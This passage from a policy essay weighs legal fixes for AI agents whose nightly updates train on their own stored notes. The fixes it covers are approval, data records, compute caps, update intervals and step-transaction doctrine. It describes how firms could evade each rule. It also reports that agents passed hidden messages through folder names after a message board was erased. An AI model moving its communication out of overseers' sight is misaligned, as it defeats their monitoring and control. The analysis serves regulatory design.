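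A capability rule also has to use a fixed level. If regulators compared each update only with the previous night's model and allowed a gain of up to 1%, a year of updates could in principle multiply ability by about 38 (1.01³⁶⁵). The experiments so far suggest that gains plateau long before that. Even with a fixed level, the rule would let a company train harmful habits into a weak agent every night, because a habit such as deleting files doesn't make an agent more capable.

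### What each repair would cost

The simplest fix is to draft the law more carefully. It could exempt storing notes and reading them back into the context, and state that the exemption doesn't cover using the notes to change weights. That would settle any argument about the exemption, but lawmakers would still have to decide which training to allow. Five other fixes address that problem.

| Repair | Ordinary training it would catch | What inspectors could verify |
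|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each update | Automatic and personalised updates | That someone approved, but not how carefully |
| Source records for training data | None if the law only requires records, a great deal if it bans agents' data | That the records match the training run, but not where every text began |
| Summed compute | Routine updates at large companies, if the limit is low | Total chip use, more easily than its purpose |
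| A minimum interval | Every frequent update, including urgent fixes | Whether the main weights changed between inspections |
| Treating linked steps as one act | Possibly any training on an agent's logs | Plans and contracts, usually after the training |

**Human approval** would add little work for a developer that trains one large model a few times a year, since people already approve those runs, but it would add a lot for automatic updates. Salesforce, which sells software for building agents, says that manual approval can work well for one or two agents but that companies with 10 to 100 need more automatic controls. Salesforce has a commercial interest in this claim, but a simple calculation supports it. If an assistant had a million users with an adapter each, and a reviewer spent one minute on each nightly update, the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour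 shifts. Spam filters and fraud detectors also retrain automatically, so the law would have to exclude them or cover only general-purpose models.

Approval also helps only if the reviewer has information that the loop lacks. Suppose the 50 MB rule is false and the reviewer sees a list of 300 successful uploads of split files. The reviewer will probably approve the update, because the evidence comes from the same agent that made the mistake. An inspector could check whether someone signed the form, and perhaps how long they had it open, but not whether they could have caught the error.

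**Source records** would list where each training example came from, including which agent wrote the underlying note and when. They are the least restrictive fix if the law only requires companies to keep them. Keeping them takes storage and engineering work, but companies need much of the same information to delete a bad lesson. If the law used the records to ban training on agents' experience, however, it would also cover systems like Composer and much of the reinforcement learning that developers use to build agents.

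A nightly run is small enough for inspectors to repeat, so they could check these records by training on the declared data and comparing the resulting weights with the company's. This would expose undeclared data if the company made its training exactly repeatable. It wouldn't expose false claims about where the data came from, because once a model has rewritten a note into 50 practice questions, nothing in the questions shows which agent had the original experience. Records can also omit a memory that nobody knows about. Soon after OpenAI rebuilt the file service and erased the message board, agents were passing messages through folder names in another location.

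A limit on **summed compute** would stop a company from evading the rule by splitting one large training run into many small ones. A high limit on each model's total would hardly affect ordinary fine-tuning. Every large developer would quickly exceed a company-wide limit, whatever its models were learning. Either limit would still allow generated adapters and small updates that teach a model something dangerous.

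Inspectors could automate this repair more easily than the others. Keep the Future Human, a proposal for limiting advanced AI, would have chips report their computation both to the people responsible for them and directly to an international agency. The reports would need to include more than total computation, because the agency would have to separate training from ordinary use and know which model each run belonged to.

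**A minimum interval** of 90 days would reduce the number of updates from 365 a year to about four. That would leave time to test each version and fit Tallam's advice that reviews should keep pace with the deepest changing part of an agent. But it wouldn't stop the two-step route, because the agent could add to its notes for 90 days and the company could then train on all of them at once. A company could also keep 90 copies of the model and update a different one each night, unless the law counted them as one system.

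This repair would disrupt normal work more than any of the others. It would end Composer's cycle of releases every few hours, and it would delay fixes for security flaws unless the law made an exception, which companies might then use for other updates. Checking that the main weights haven't changed is fairly simple. An inspector can compute a short fingerprint from the file, then compute it again later and compare the two. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal a new adapter, so the inspector would also need to see what the company loads with the model.

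### Treating linked steps as one act

American tax law has long dealt with people who reach a forbidden result through permitted steps. The Tax Adviser's *A walk through the step-transaction doctrine* (2021) explains that courts can treat formally separate steps as one transaction if they belong together. In one case, a company sold a subsidiary, bought back nearly all of the subsidiary's assets and claimed a tax loss on the sale. The court treated the sale and repurchase as one transaction and disallowed the loss.

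Courts choose between three tests. The table shows how each applies to a company that sells an agent with nightly consolidation, and to a second company that kept its logs for debugging and decided a year later to train on them.

| Test | Question | Nightly consolidation | Old debugging logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End result | Did the parties intend the final result from the start? | Yes | Probably not |
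| Interdependence | Would the first step have been pointless without the others? | No, because the notes are useful anyway | No |
| Binding commitment | Did the first step commit anyone to the later ones? | Perhaps, if the training is automatic | No |

The interdependence test is a serious problem for a regulator because the company can always give a separate reason for keeping notes. They help an agent the next morning whether or not anyone trains on them. Courts seldom use the binding-commitment test. The end-result test fits nightly consolidation best, but it has limits. In *Esmark*, the Tax Court respected each step because it had permanent economic consequences, even though there was an overall plan and the company wanted to reduce its taxes. In *Weikel*, the court declined to join the steps because the final deal was still under negotiation when the taxpayer took the first one. An AI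 company that hadn't yet decided whether to train on its logs could make a similar defence.

The Tax Adviser also advises taxpayers who want to keep their steps separate to give each step its own business purpose, avoid agreeing on the final result in advance, and avoid dealing only with related parties. An AI company could do the same by keeping notes that are useful in themselves, postponing the decision to train, and selling the notes to an unrelated company.

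Waiting longer between the steps might help the company, but not reliably. The law firm Wood LLP notes that courts have combined steps taken several years apart and now look more at intent than at timing. The doctrine can also help the party the government is pursuing. In *Clark*, a man gave up his company in a merger and received shares and $3.25 million in cash. The tax authority wanted to treat the cash as a dividend from his old company. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the merger as a whole and applied the lower capital gains tax.

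An AI law could use a test that doesn't depend on intent. It could treat the two steps as one whenever a company trains a model on experience that an earlier version stored, then replaces that version with the new model. That would cover the agent's own update, the script, the approved update and, in most cases, the next model trained on pooled logs. It would miss exported memory if an unrelated company did the training. It would also cover much ordinary development, so lawmakers would probably have to limit it to updates above some level of computation or capability, or to unreviewed updates.

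Inspectors could look for evidence of linked steps in contracts, internal messages and training code, but courts usually decide such questions long after the event. A tax authority that wins its case can still collect the money. An AI regulator could order a company to stop using the model, but other people would still have copies if the company had already published the weights.
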